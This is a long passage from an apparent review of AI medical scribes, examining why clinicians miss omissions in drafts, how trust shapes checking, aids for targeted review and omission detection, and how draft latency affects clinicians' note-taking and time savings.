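### Why missing facts are hard to notice

To correct a draft that says a patient has diabetes, a doctor needs only to know that the patient doesn't have it. Anderson and colleagues point out that to correct an omission, the clinician must notice the gap and also recall what belongs in it. In the Californian pilot, another draft left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medicine. Nothing in such a draft prompts the reader to think of weight loss.

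Omissions get harder to notice as time passes. The physicians in the pilot typically reviewed their drafts 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of the reviews came more than 21 hours later. These times are for the research questionnaire, and the doctors may have signed some notes sooner. After several hours, a doctor has usually seen other patients with similar complaints and may rely mainly on the draft to remember the visit, which makes it hard to tell what the draft left out. The true rate of omissions in the pilot could therefore be higher than 18%.

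Language models also have difficulty spotting omissions, even though they don't have to rely on memory. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the audit, tested whether models given the full transcript could spot bad notes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, they scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at recognising notes with added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for notes with a missing fact.

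Good writing makes all types of error harder to see. Kuhn warns that clinicians may not check a note as closely as they should if it reads as if a clinician wrote it. People often take clumsy text as a sign of careless work, and in notes typed by hand the two may well go together, but a scribe's draft can be wrong without being clumsy. The Dutch scribe's "plant care" is an obvious mistake, whereas a draft that turns "yesterday" into an exact date looks more precise than what the patient said. Fox and colleagues expect readers to miss errors like this, though they did not test it.

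A draft can also influence someone who already knows what happened. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, 2026) describes a trial in which 47 first-year medical students at Yale wrote a note about a simulated patient, then saw a scribe's version and revised their own. The quality of most of the note barely changed, but average scores for the opening statement of the patient's problem fell from 69.1 to 59.6 out of 100, probably because students copied the scribe's shorter wording. The marking scheme required this statement to say how long the symptom had lasted, but only 17% of the scribe's notes did so.

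The fall was at the edge of statistical significance and was one of ten comparisons, so it could be due to chance. More than half of the students noticed that the scribe had left out important details, which suggests that writing their own note first gave them some protection. Clinicians who use a scribe usually start from its draft, so they don't have that protection.

### How trust affects checking

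Clinicians who use scribes generally know that drafts contain mistakes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British GPs who used the tools, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. Of these GPs, 38% said there were more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% said the same about patients with complex histories. It is sensible for a GP to read those drafts more carefully than the one for a simple sore throat.

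In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, one junior doctor who tried a scribe in a simulated ward round was impressed by the detail, while another said that "you need to go back and review everything". Clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered their scribe safe as long as someone checked each note before submitting it.

How people check drafts can differ from how they recommend checking them. The clearest figures on actual practice come from a Romanian hospital where staff used general chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, to write letters and discharge summaries. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 regular users, who said they checked an average of 70% of the texts line by line. Of these users, 64% reported finding an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted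 the tools more tended to check less.

The link between trust and checking was fairly weak, and it was based on users' own estimates at one hospital. The survey also can't show which came first. Some users may have trusted the tool because it had served them well. Others may never have checked closely enough to find its mistakes, so their trust could have grown because they missed them.

Clinicians may also check drafts less as a product proves reliable, as delegates described at a workshop held by Britain's medicines and devices regulator. Bala (2026), writing in Medical Economics, makes the same point about the Californian pilot, citing the finding that doctors left nearly 15% of drafts unedited. That is weak evidence of carelessness, because 68% of the drafts the doctors rated had received a perfect score. A rise in unedited notes over time with no improvement in the software would be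 more worrying, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that health systems monitor for it.

There is less evidence that trust falls. Stoiacovici and colleagues cite research in which people who saw an algorithm make a mistake sometimes abandoned it even when it outperformed them. One alarming hallucination might likewise lead a clinician to abandon a scribe, but a dozen unnoticed omissions would not. Clinicians' trust may therefore depend more on how visible a product's errors are than on how many it makes.

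### Whether a signature makes a draft safe

Regulators rely heavily on the clinician's review. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to check is not classed as a medical device, and that classification depends on the clinician actually checking the summary. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance, finds that documents about scribes agree most clearly on the need for verification, although they define it differently.

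*From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use scribes, notes that clinician review works as a safeguard only if clinicians are good at reviewing and actually do it, and that published studies of scribes show neither. The argument for relying on clinicians is still reasonable, because they were present, know the patient, and can correct a draft before it affects anyone. The physicians in California found the false diabetes diagnosis and the unwanted aspirin, but they were looking for specific kinds of error as part of a study.

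In the closest direct test, a simulation cited by Anderson and colleagues, clinicians edited AI-drafted replies to patients and often missed clinically relevant errors. The results may not apply to scribe notes, which are longer but follow a conversation the clinician may remember. Fox and colleagues say the obvious next step is a similar test of scribe drafts at a realistic reading speed.

Other evidence is indirect. In a comparison by employees of a scribe company, clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed many errors, or the automated reviewer may have flagged correct text. In dictated notes, errors can remain after clinicians sign them. Anderson and colleagues report errors in between 4.8% and 71% of signed dictated notes, a range so wide that it probably reflects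 different ways of counting.

In the Californian pilot, 5.3% of drafts contained a potentially serious error, so a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would receive about one such draft daily. Even if the doctor caught nine out of ten, about one would enter the record every two working weeks. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) adds that clinicians may copy an error into later notes, where it can affect treatment and billing.

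A signature establishes who is responsible for the note but doesn't show how carefully anyone read it. A doctor reading a long draft at the end of a clinic may not be able to give every line the same attention.

### Checking the likeliest errors first

One response is to tell clinicians where to look. Kuhn recommends a targeted review for the mistakes that scribes predictably make, instead of a general instruction to proofread. Fox and colleagues suggest five checks based on their audit:

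- Do the allergies, medicines and doses match what people said?
- Could this consultation have included the examination in the note?
- Did anyone establish the patient's name and sex, if the health record doesn't supply them?
- If the clinician told the patient a likely diagnosis, is it in the note?
- Does the note describe a test or prescription as done when it was only a plan?

The question about the diagnosis is particularly useful because clinicians only have to remember one specific thing and look for it in the note, rather than notice an omission unprompted. Neither Kuhn nor Fox and colleagues tested whether such a list helps clinicians catch more errors. The list could also distract them from errors that aren't on it.

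Another aid is a link from each sentence in the draft to the words in the transcript that support it. A clinician who doubts that the patient mentioned an aspirin allergy can then check the transcript instead of relying on memory. This should help most with hallucinations, reversed meanings and remarks attributed to the wrong speaker. It would help less with a misheard drug name, because the transcript would contain the same mistake, and some products keep no recording to check the transcript against. The clinician also has to suspect an error before following the link, and is least likely to do so when the error is plausible.

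Links can't reveal an omission, since a missing sentence has no link. To find omissions, the software has to list the important facts in the transcript and check whether each one reached the note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this approach. The more cautious version flagged 24.6% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. It also named the missing fact, so a clinician could check it quickly. A second version caught 36.9% but wrongly flagged 6.2%, and gave only a score.

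If 18 out of 100 drafts contained an omission, as in the Californian pilot, the cautious version would catch about four of them and raise about two false alarms, while the second would catch about seven and raise five. The detection and false-alarm rates behind these estimates come from test notes with a fact deliberately removed, and the settings used didn't transfer to the commercial scribes' notes without adjustment. Both versions also fail to flag a fact that is missing from the section where a doctor would look for it but appears elsewhere in the note. Such a tool could be useful, but a clinician who assumed that drafts without warnings were complete would still sign most of the incomplete ones.

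## How long a draft takes to appear and what causes the delay

Every step between speech and draft takes time, but clinicians mainly notice the steps that run after the consultation, because the others run while they are still talking with the patient. Software that checks a draft for omissions can't finish until the draft exists, so each check adds to the wait.

### Where the time goes

Live transcription software processes sound in short pieces and usually starts on each piece only after it ends. If a piece lasts five seconds, speech recognition begins five seconds after the first word in it is spoken, and the language model can start only once the transcript is ready.

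*A Proactive EMR Assistant for Doctor-Patient Dialogue* (Pan, Liu and You, 2026) sets a time budget for each of these steps in a prototype that drafts the record and suggests the doctor's next question. It allows 250 to 600 milliseconds for the text to appear after a piece of speech ends, 20 to 60 milliseconds to restore punctuation, and 120 to 250 milliseconds to extract the clinical facts. Punctuation has to be restored because raw transcripts can run together, as in "gets a little better after sitting left shoulder sometimes sore". The whole cycle should take 0.65 to 1.53 seconds. These figures are design targets for a workstation with three graphics processors, not measurements, and they exclude the wait for the piece of speech to end.

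Language models also take time to start writing. *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a study of voice agents that talk to patients, cites benchmarks in which four fast models took 0.6 to 1.1 seconds to begin answering a long prompt. Models that reason before they answer can take several seconds or more. Longer notes take longer to write.

Transcribing during the visit leaves less to do at the end. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* timed six products in Canada after simulated 15-minute consultations. Five transcribed live and finished the note in an average of 21 to 54 seconds. The sixth didn't, and took 1 minute 40 seconds. The lack of live transcription may explain the longer wait, but it's hard to be sure from one product.

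Most studies stop timing when the draft is ready, though the clinician may still have to move it into the health record. Users of four of the six Canadian products had to copy and paste the note. Users of the Singapore tool did too, and Tan and colleagues counted this step in total documentation time but didn't time it separately.

### From hours to seconds

In some early commercial scribes, human review caused the longest delay. In *Nuance DAX 2021* (2021), a report by the healthcare technology research firm KLAS, customers said that Nuance had human reviewers check the notes generated by its AI scribe, Dragon Ambient eXperience (DAX). One chief medical officer said a note came back "within a few hours". KLAS interviewed only 13 people at 10 organisations, but this delay is similar to the several hours that the remote human scribe took in Boston.

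Nuance was already trying to remove human review. *Dax Express Pilot Evaluation* (Liu, Hetherington and colleagues, 2023), the protocol for a trial at the American health system Atrium Health, describes two versions of the company's scribe. With DAX, a Nuance employee still reviewed each note before the clinician received it. The new DAX Express used a GPT model and produced the note "in real-time", with no human review. The protocol doesn't specify how many seconds that meant.

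Atrium Health introduced the automated product, later called DAX Copilot, to 112 clinicians between June and August 2023. Liu, Hetherington and colleagues (2024) report survey answers from the trial, but no timings, in *AI-Powered Clinical Documentation and Clinicians’ Electronic Health Record Experience*. *Can the Administrative Loads of Physicians be Alleviated by AI-Facilitated Clinical Documentation?* describes the automated product's drafts as instantaneous, and *Ambient AI Documentation and Patient Satisfaction in Outpatient Care* describes them as available within seconds. Duggan and colleagues say the draft usually arrived in less than a minute. In all three accounts, the draft appears after the visit, so "real time" here doesn't mean that the note grows on screen while the patient talks.

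Removing the reviewer probably saved far more time than any later software improvement could. It also left the clinician as the only person checking the draft.

### Six model calls in about 14 seconds

Morse and colleagues report that the Included Health scribe transcribes the visit with Whisper, then sends three simultaneous requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o, one for each section it drafts. When a section comes back, the software sends it to the model again to be checked, so each note takes six calls. The software then joins the checked sections. It also writes instructions for the patient. The median time to deliver the note and instructions was 14.4 seconds.

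If w is the time to write a section and c the time to check it, the wait is roughly:

delay = transcription + the longest of (w₁ + c₁), (w₂ + c₂) and (w₃ + c₃) + joining

Suppose each of three sections takes five seconds to write and three to check. The six calls would take 24 seconds if run one after another, but only eight if the sections were processed in parallel.

The saving depends on all three sections coming back promptly, because the note isn't complete until the slowest one arrives. If one section in 20 is slow, perhaps because a server is busy, and the delays are independent, about 14% of notes will have at least one slow section.

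Writing the sections separately may also make the note less consistent. The model writes each section without access to the other two, and each check appears to cover only one section. A drug could therefore have one dose in the history and another in the plan without any check comparing them. Morse and colleagues don't report how often this happens, how long the checks take or how many errors they remove.

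### How long other scribes take

Published delays for other systems mostly fall between ten seconds and a minute. Hoekman, Mehri and colleagues (2026) played ten scripted consultations to three commercial products (*Three Ambient Listening Systems in Simulated Dutch-Language Multispeaker and Multidialect Clinical Encounters*). Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) studied 248 notes at a Melbourne hospital (*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*). Doss, Aryee and colleagues (2026) built a prototype for a hand surgeon using Whisper and GPT-3.5, a much older language model (*Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*). *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, a primary care pilot, gives the delay as a share of consultation length, or about 40 seconds for a ten-minute visit.

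| Study | Delay | What the clock covered |
|---|---|---|
| Akhlaghi and colleagues | About 10 seconds | Generating the note; starting point not given |
| Tan and colleagues | Usually 10 to 30 seconds | End of consultation to finished draft |
| Hoekman and colleagues | Medians of 13.5, 17.5 and 22 seconds | Pressing "generate summary" to finished draft |
| Morse and colleagues | Median of 14.4 seconds | Note and patient instructions; starting point not given |
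| Doss and colleagues | Average of 48.4 seconds | Transcribing and writing, without the upload |
| *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction* | Average of 6.63% of consultation length | Audio upload to finished draft |

These figures are a poor basis for choosing a product because their starting points differ. A system that transcribes live has done much of its processing before the clinician presses the button, while the surgeon's prototype did all of it afterwards.

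Some reports on large deployments don't say how long a note takes to appear. *Berta* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scribe, an adapted version of which was used by 198 emergency physicians in Alberta for 22,148 sessions. The paper reports the scribe's cost and growth in detail, but leaves the time to create a note to a later evaluation. Users also have to copy each note into the health record.

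### What a median hides

A median of 14.4 seconds means that half the notes took longer, possibly much longer. Morse and colleagues plot the range but give no figure for the slowest notes. Hoekman and colleagues publish every timing, so readers can see how much longer than the median the slowest notes took.

| Product | Median | Average | Longest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OurMind | 13.5 seconds | 15.6 seconds | 36 seconds |
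| Autoscriber | 17.5 seconds | 63.3 seconds | 332 seconds |
| Juvoly | 22 seconds | 26.9 seconds | 77 seconds |

Autoscriber's median time was shorter than Juvoly's, but two of its ten drafts took 171 and 332 seconds. In both consultations, the patient kept digressing. The other products handled the same two recordings in 13 to 21 seconds, so digression alone doesn't explain the delay. A network fault is possible, since each product was timed only once per recording. However, it would be quite a coincidence if a fault affected only these two drafts. The researchers tested versions from December 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

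In a clinic with ten-minute appointments, a 332-second wait takes up more than half of the next patient's slot. The doctor can wait and run late, or see the next patient and check the draft afterwards, when it is harder to remember what the draft left out. Slow drafts may also come when the doctor is already running late. The Canadian products generally took longer after long consultations, complex topics and wandering conversations, which are the visits most likely to overrun.

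Hospitals would learn more from the 95th percentile, the time within which 19 out of 20 drafts arrive. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would wait longer than that about once a day.

A delay matters little if the clinician has something else to do. In the study by Doss and colleagues, the hand surgeon took an average of 81.2 seconds to write a note and 55.1 seconds to edit the AI's version. The software needed 48.4 seconds to produce a draft, so waiting for it and then editing it would have taken 103.5 seconds, longer than writing the note without AI. In practice, the surgeon saved time by editing the drafts in the middle or at the end of the day.

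### Writing the note during the consultation

Incremental generation produces the note in stages during the consultation, so little remains to be done at the end. Knoll and colleagues converted Babylon's software to work this way from an earlier model that needed the complete transcript. To retrain the model, they matched sentences in existing notes to similar sentences in the transcripts, which gave them examples of what to write after each new piece of conversation.

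They also restricted the model to adding text. Once clinicians had checked a line, they could rely on it staying the same and didn't have to reread the note every time it grew. But the model couldn't correct what it had already written. In this made-up example, a patient gives the wrong dose of a blood pressure drug and later finds the box.

| Moment | The patient says | Note that only grows | Note written at the end |
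|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 2 | "I take ramipril, ten milligrams" | "Takes ramipril 10 mg" | Nothing yet |
| Minute 8 | "Oh, the box says five" | Adds "Ramipril dose is 5 mg" | Nothing yet |
| After the visit | | Both doses remain | "Takes ramipril 5 mg" |

The growing note now contains two conflicting doses, and the clinician has to delete the first. This is still a fairly good outcome. The second remark doesn't name the drug, so a model given only the latest piece of conversation might not connect "five" with it, which would leave only the wrong dose in the note.

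A model that receives the whole transcript can see corrections made during the consultation. *AegisVox* (2026) instructs its model to preserve "the final state after corrections" when writing notes, which is possible only if the correction is in the text the model receives. Having the whole transcript doesn't guarantee a correct note, as the withdrawn thumb splint in the audit by Fox and colleagues showed.

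What a patient says later also affects what belongs in the note. A patient may mention a long flight in the first minute and a swollen calf in the seventh. The flight sounds like small talk until the swollen calf suggests a blood clot, and by then a model that writes the note incrementally may have left the flight out.

A live scribe could instead rewrite earlier lines and highlight the changes. That would fix the dose, but the clinician would have to notice that a line they had already checked was different.

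### Collecting facts first

Hansen and colleagues, who all work for Corti, say most scribes wait until the end of the consultation to draft the note, partly because language models are expensive to run and partly because a complete transcript helps the model write a coherent note. Corti's FactsR method runs models throughout the visit to build a list of short clinical facts, then writes the note at the end.

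The software processes the transcript in overlapping stretches. For each stretch, a model proposes facts based on the new words and the list of facts so far. A second model checks each fact, and a third rewrites any that fail, up to a set number of attempts. The clinician can add or remove facts during the visit. When the visit ends, another model writes the note from the list.

In principle, this suits the patient with the ramipril box, because the software can update the list before any of the note is written. Hansen and colleagues didn't test corrections of that kind. The last model also works from the facts without the transcript, so it can't recover anything the earlier models missed.

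The FactsR report used software to score notes from FactsR and from a standard draft on the PriMock57 consultations. FactsR covered slightly more of what the doctors had written, 81.4% against 80.2%, and a larger share of its text was relevant, 87.8% against 85.1%. But the share of statements that the software could trace to the transcript fell from 97.1% to 92.2%. That loss is larger than either gain, and it casts some doubt on the report's description of FactsR as a safer method.

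The scores rose much further when the researchers simulated a clinician editing the list, with coverage reaching 93.1%. This took an average of 6.3 deletions and 4.1 additions per note. The researchers used the doctor's finished note both to choose the edits and to score the result, so the method largely guaranteed the improvement. The simulation also assumes that a clinician has time for about ten edits per note. The report doesn't state how long the delays were, so it can't show how much time FactsR saves at the end of a visit.

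### What a faster draft gives up

For a given design, a faster draft usually means less context or less checking. A live note can draw only on what has been said so far, while a note written from the full transcript has to wait until the conversation ends. Checking the draft adds more time. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) describes software that maps the concepts in a transcript, looks for any missing from the draft and has the model revise the draft. The software could map the concepts while the model writes the first draft, but the comparison and revision have to come afterwards.

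This trade-off is much less obvious between products, where a longer delay may just be due to slower software. OurMind was the fastest of the three Dutch products and also had the best average quality score, 4.26 out of five. Autoscriber was the slowest on average and scored lowest, at 3.82, although its 171-second draft contained the highest-rated treatment plan for that consultation. In Canada, the three products with "excellent" notes took 42 to 54 seconds, while the two fastest products and the slowest were rated "good".

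When a note arrives after the visit, editing time may matter more than a few seconds of waiting. Figures from Akhlaghi and colleagues work out at about 10 seconds to generate each note, 45 to read it and 95 to edit it. They estimated the reading and editing times from typical reading and typing speeds instead of timing doctors, and the authors' affiliations include the supplier. Still, at the typing speed they assumed, a check that added ten seconds would make up that time by saving the doctor from typing about nine words. During a live consultation, the patient could move on to another symptom in those ten seconds.

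## Whether slow output sends clinicians back to writing their own notes

Knoll and colleagues thought the speed of the output might affect whether clinicians used a scribe at all. They argued that if it was too slow, clinicians would have to go back to writing their own notes to avoid missing important information. This claim rests on three small studies at Babylon, each with five GPs, and it concerns notes that appear during the consultation. Most current products show no note until the visit ends, so by this reasoning their users would still be writing their own notes.

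### Three designs on video

Knoll and colleagues interviewed clinicians about their note-taking habits, then showed five other GPs three videos of mock consultations, each with a different software design. The first design displayed a full transcript during the call and added a note at the end. The second displayed nothing until the note appeared at the end of the call. The third built up a note on screen while the patient was talking.

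All five GPs disliked the live transcript. They expected it to distract them because it put so much text on the screen and each sentence appeared a little late. They were also uneasy about the two designs that showed the note only at the end, since they wouldn't know whether the software was picking up the important points.

The clinicians strongly preferred the live note because it would let them check the software's work during the consultation and remind them what they had already asked. Suppose a patient says that a chest pain spreads to the left arm, and the note doesn't mention the arm. A GP who sees the gap a minute later can type the missing words or ask again. If the note appeared only after the call, the GP would have to remember the remark to notice that it was missing.

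The researchers had expected saving time to be the software's main attraction, but the GPs thought it would be more useful for letting them concentrate on the patient. That is slightly at odds with their choice of design, because a note that grows during the call gives them something else to look at.

Knoll and colleagues based their claim about speed on this round, writing cautiously that output speed "might impact clinician uptake". The GPs had compared a note during the call with a note after it, but not a fast live note with a slow one. Their answers are reasonable evidence that they wanted a live note, but not of how slow it could be before they would stop using it.

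### A clinician playing the software

Five more GPs then tried a prototype in mock video consultations. Each GP had three consultations with an actor, one each for a urinary infection, sinusitis and a mental health problem. One of the researchers, also a Babylon clinician, stood in for the note-writing software, listening to the call and adding the note to the GP's screen one sentence at a time from prepared text that matched the actor's script. This method, called a Wizard-of-Oz test, is a cheap way to find out how people would use a product before anyone builds it.

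Two of the five GPs said the output was too slow. When the researchers asked about speed, all five said near-real-time output would be highly desirable, so they could check that the note included the important information before the conversation moved on. The second result is weaker evidence because few people would ask for a slower tool. The delay came from a person selecting and inserting sentences, and Knoll and colleagues don't report how long it was.

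They sorted the GPs' behaviour into three styles:

- Post-call comparers took their own notes as usual and ignored the output until the call ended. They then compared the two versions and added any missing details to their own.
- Real-time observers glanced at the output from time to time. If the information was there, they turned back to the patient, and if it wasn't, they typed it themselves.
- Real-time augmenters thought the output was good enough but too slow to prompt follow-up questions. They typed quick notes to use during the call and replaced them with the fuller generated text at the end.

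The augmenters are the best evidence that slow output sends clinicians back to writing their own notes, because the delay did lead them to do so. But they still used the generated text in the final note, so the delay added some typing without making them give up the tool.

All five GPs were post-call comparers in their first consultation. By their last, according to the paper, 40% were augmenters, 35% comparers and 25% observers. These percentages can't be shares of the five GPs or of the 15 consultations, because 35% of either is not a whole number. The paper doesn't explain them, so it is safest to conclude only that some GPs began to use the output during the call while others still left it until the end.

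The GPs' first consultations were more disjointed because they kept glancing at the output, but with practice they took fewer notes of their own. Two GPs read the generated note back to the patient near the end of the call to check that it matched the patient's account. This safeguard is useful, but it only works if the note arrives before the call ends.

### Three weeks of real consultations

Babylon then built a live version, which five GPs used with real patients for three weeks. It drafted only the history and examination. The researchers had removed diagnoses and treatment advice from its training data to make its mistakes less likely to influence a GP's decisions. They also told the GPs to keep recording the key information themselves. The GPs therefore had to write part of every note, however fast the software was.

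| GP | Consultations | Generated text copied into the GP's note | Final note matching the generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 97% | 50% |
| D | 18 | 50% | 34% |
| C | 69 | 42% | 22% |
| B | 81 | 23% | 13% |
| E | 38 | 13% | 19% |

The last column is an estimate based on matching sequences of words. GP E's final notes matched more of the text than E copied, perhaps because E typed some of the same words independently.

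The five GPs copied an average of about 52% of the generated text across all 307 consultations. Without GP A, who did a third of the consultations, the average falls to about 30%. The share each GP copied ranged from 13% to 97%, and differences in speed are unlikely to explain this because they all used the same software. Personal habits probably mattered more, though some GPs may also have been less patient with a delay.

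At first, all five clinicians ignored the output and took their own notes. By the end, all were copying at least some of it, though they always edited it first. They corrected errors, split the text into paragraphs and changed phrases such as "on Saturday" to a date.

The GPs also rated three parts of their work from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), before and after the test. Focusing on the patient improved most, as the GPs who watched the videos had predicted, with the average rating rising from 6.2 to 8.3. Multitasking rose from 5.8 to 6.8, and writing the note within the ten-minute appointment from 4.8 to 5.5. All five GPs wanted to continue using the tool. These results are encouraging, but they come from five people who had agreed in advance to use the software, with no comparison group.

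The researchers saw all five GPs go back to manual notes in difficult consultations, including those involving mental health, several connected problems or patients who explained at great length. The delay in output may have had nothing to do with this. The software could only add text, so it probably worked poorly when a patient returned to an earlier problem. A GP might also write more in a complicated case to think it through. The GPs had never stopped taking their own notes, so going back to manual notes meant only that they stopped using the generated ones.

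The live test by Knoll and colleagues couldn't confirm that clinicians need notes in real time, because all five GPs had the live version and nobody used a slower one for comparison. Knoll and colleagues say it did confirm this, but they acknowledge that the samples were small and that three weeks may not represent long-term use.

### Reminders and distractions

An earlier study in Toronto is relevant because its physicians saw no generated notes until they had finished with all their patients. *Automating Clinical Documentation with Digital Scribes* (Li, Crampton and colleagues, 2021) reports that 24 family physicians each saw three or four actors playing patients. Half took notes as usual, and the researchers asked the other half only to talk.

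The physicians who didn't take notes seemed more uneasy. They paused more and repeated more questions. Some said they had trouble remembering what the patient had told them, and one wanted a visual cue because family practice covers so many kinds of problems. Another normally used the seconds spent typing to think about what to say next. A live note could remind this doctor what the patient had said, but it wouldn't provide that time to think.

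Live text can also distract physicians. One physician preferred not to have the words on screen as they appeared, expecting to be tempted to check that the software had caught everything. The actors found the physicians who took no notes more attentive, and a live note could undo some of that benefit if the doctor keeps looking at it.

Corti's list of facts could be a compromise, since it should take less reading than a transcript or a full note. Hansen and colleagues compare checking the list to glancing at a notepad, but they simulated the clinician's edits, so their results can't show whether doctors would find it less distracting.

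Li and colleagues also compared notes written by software, by software with a medical resident's corrections, and by the resident alone. The physicians reviewed all three kinds after their last patient and gave them median scores of 2, 3 and 8 out of 10, respectively. One physician said of the resident's notes, "I would use this if the system consistently produced this quality."

The physicians always saw the resident's notes last, which may have affected the scores. But the gap in scores is large, and they had waited until the end of the session for all three. This suggests that doctors will accept a late note if it is good enough. The low-scoring software dates from 2021, and current scribes write far better notes.

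### Scribes that write the note afterwards

A more recent Toronto study measured whether doctors keep writing when the scribe produces a draft only at the end. Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine primary care physicians. Each saw four simulated patients, writing two of the notes themselves and using a commercial scribe for the other two. With the scribe, they could still write reminders by hand.

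The nine physicians hardly took their own notes when they used the scribe. They wrote by hand for an average of 1.7 seconds per consultation and did no typing during the visit, compared with an average of 194 seconds of typing without the scribe. This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that a doctor who can't see the note will keep a separate one. However, the researchers had told the physicians to use the scribe for documentation, six of them had used one before, and no real patient would be harmed if they forgot something.

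Some of the work moved to the end of the visit. Finishing the note after the conversation ended took an average of 209 seconds with the scribe and 155 without it, though the difference could be due to chance. Waiting for the draft took 28.7 seconds on average, about half of the extra time. Murray and colleagues report that the scribe reduced documentation time by 69%, but this excludes the wait. Including it would make the reduction about 60%.

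In Singapore, Tan and colleagues counted the wait for the draft as documentation time, which still fell by 15%, from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation. The study can't show whether the delay put other doctors off, because it included only clinicians who had produced at least 30 notes with the tool in the previous three months. Anyone who had given up on slow drafts would not have qualified.

Cresswell reports that clinicians in the English Midlands generally stopped typing during consultations and reviewed the draft afterwards, even though GPs there were used to writing notes as the patient talked. Some primary care staff gave up the scribe before the pilot ended, but they mainly blamed inaccurate text, limited functions and templates that were hard to change. In the 2025 interviews by Huang and colleagues, one physician most valued not having to "split my focus during the visit". A scribe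 that delivers its draft after the visit can provide that benefit, perhaps more easily than one with a live display.

Some doctors have accepted much longer delays, waiting hours for notes that a person wrote or checked. The delay may have annoyed them, but they kept using the service.

It is not entirely clear why the Babylon GPs' worries seem to have faded. Better drafts are probably part of the reason, because doctors have less need to watch software they expect to get most things right. The GPs who saw the videos were also predicting how they would feel about a tool they had never used, and people often adapt to new tools more easily than they expect. Their worry was still reasonable. Doctors are willing to take no notes and get the draft later, but that doesn't make it safe, because they may not notice what the draft leaves out.

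### Waiting where they used to type

A few GPs in the Dutch study by van Linschoten and colleagues had normally typed their notes while patients undressed for an examination. With the scribe, they had nothing to type and waited instead, which felt less efficient. Van Linschoten and colleagues suggest that losing this use of idle time may help explain why total consultation time did not clearly fall.

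GPs also found the tool inconvenient for referrals, because they needed the summary when they were often still discussing the treatment plan with the patient. By contrast, physicians in Huang and colleagues' 2026 Toronto study said they could order referrals and medicines during the visit because they no longer had to pause to type. The difference may depend on whether a referral needs a finished summary or just a few clicks.

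Faster processing would not solve either of the Dutch problems. The GP needs text before the consultation ends, so even an instant draft at the end would come too late. A live note might help, or an interim summary that the GP could request at any point. These complaints support the Babylon GPs' preference for text during the visit, but they are little help in deciding how many seconds a scribe should take.

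One Dutch GP kept taking personal notes throughout, the behaviour Knoll and colleagues predicted, but did so because the system was unreliable. Several GPs had found that summaries sometimes left out essential information or risk factors. Faster summaries with the same gaps would have given this GP no reason to stop taking notes.

Hybrid note-taking therefore has at least two causes. The augmenters at Babylon took quick notes because they needed the information sooner, while the Dutch GP took them as a backup. A supplier that saw only that doctors were typing notes could easily confuse the two and spend money on making the scribe faster when doctors wanted it to be more accurate.

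Most of the Dutch GPs did not find waiting a serious problem. Almost all said they had barely typed during consultations before the study, so they had little typing to give up. Most felt they spent less time on documentation and ran less late. One found that the tool sometimes added work, for example when they saw patients briefly between scheduled appointments. A fixed wait takes up a larger share of a two-minute visit than of a 15-minute one.

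### How much waiting adds up to in a day

A rough calculation shows how much time is at stake. Morse and colleagues report a median delay of 14.4 seconds at Included Health. For a doctor with 25 patients, that comes to

25 × 14.4 seconds = 360 seconds, or 6 minutes a day.

The Dutch GPs saved an average of 42.7 seconds of documentation per consultation. For the same 25 patients, they would save

25 × 42.7 seconds = 1,067.5 seconds, or about 17.8 minutes a day.

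The Dutch saving of 17.8 minutes already accounts for the time doctors spent waiting for the summary, which van Linschoten and colleagues included in their measurements. The two figures also come from different systems in different countries, so it would be a mistake to subtract one from the other and conclude that the doctor gains 11.8 minutes.

The 6-minute figure is also likely to be too low, because a median doesn't reflect how long the slowest drafts take.

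The table shows how much time other delays would add up to if the doctor did nothing else while waiting. The Dutch GPs used a tool made by Juvoly, whose drafts took a median of 22 seconds in the simulated test by Hoekman and colleagues. The longest delay is the average for one of the six products in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*.

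| Source of the delay | Wait per patient | Wait for 25 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Included Health's scribe | 14.4 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Juvoly in the simulated test | 22 seconds | 9.2 minutes |
| Scribes tested by Murray and colleagues | 28.7 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Slowest of six Canadian products | 100 seconds | 41.7 minutes |

The Dutch result also gives a rough idea of how long a delay would cancel the time saved. If each draft had arrived 42.7 seconds later and the GPs had done nothing else while waiting, the average saving would have disappeared. If their drafts took about 22 seconds, as in the simulated test, the break-even delay would be about 65 seconds in total. Most products are faster than this, but the slowest Canadian one is not.

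A doctor who loses time overall might still keep the scribe because it makes consultations less tiring. Doctors can also use the wait to wash their hands, or they can see the next patient and edit the drafts in batches, like the hand surgeon studied by Doss and colleagues. The primary care pilot in *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction* didn't count processing time as lost because the software ran in the background.

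Checking the draft usually takes longer than waiting for it. In the same primary care pilot, review took 15.2% of the consultation's length. For a ten-minute visit, this is about 91 seconds, compared with about 40 seconds of processing. Halving the review time would save slightly more than removing the wait.

### Emergency departments and hospital wards

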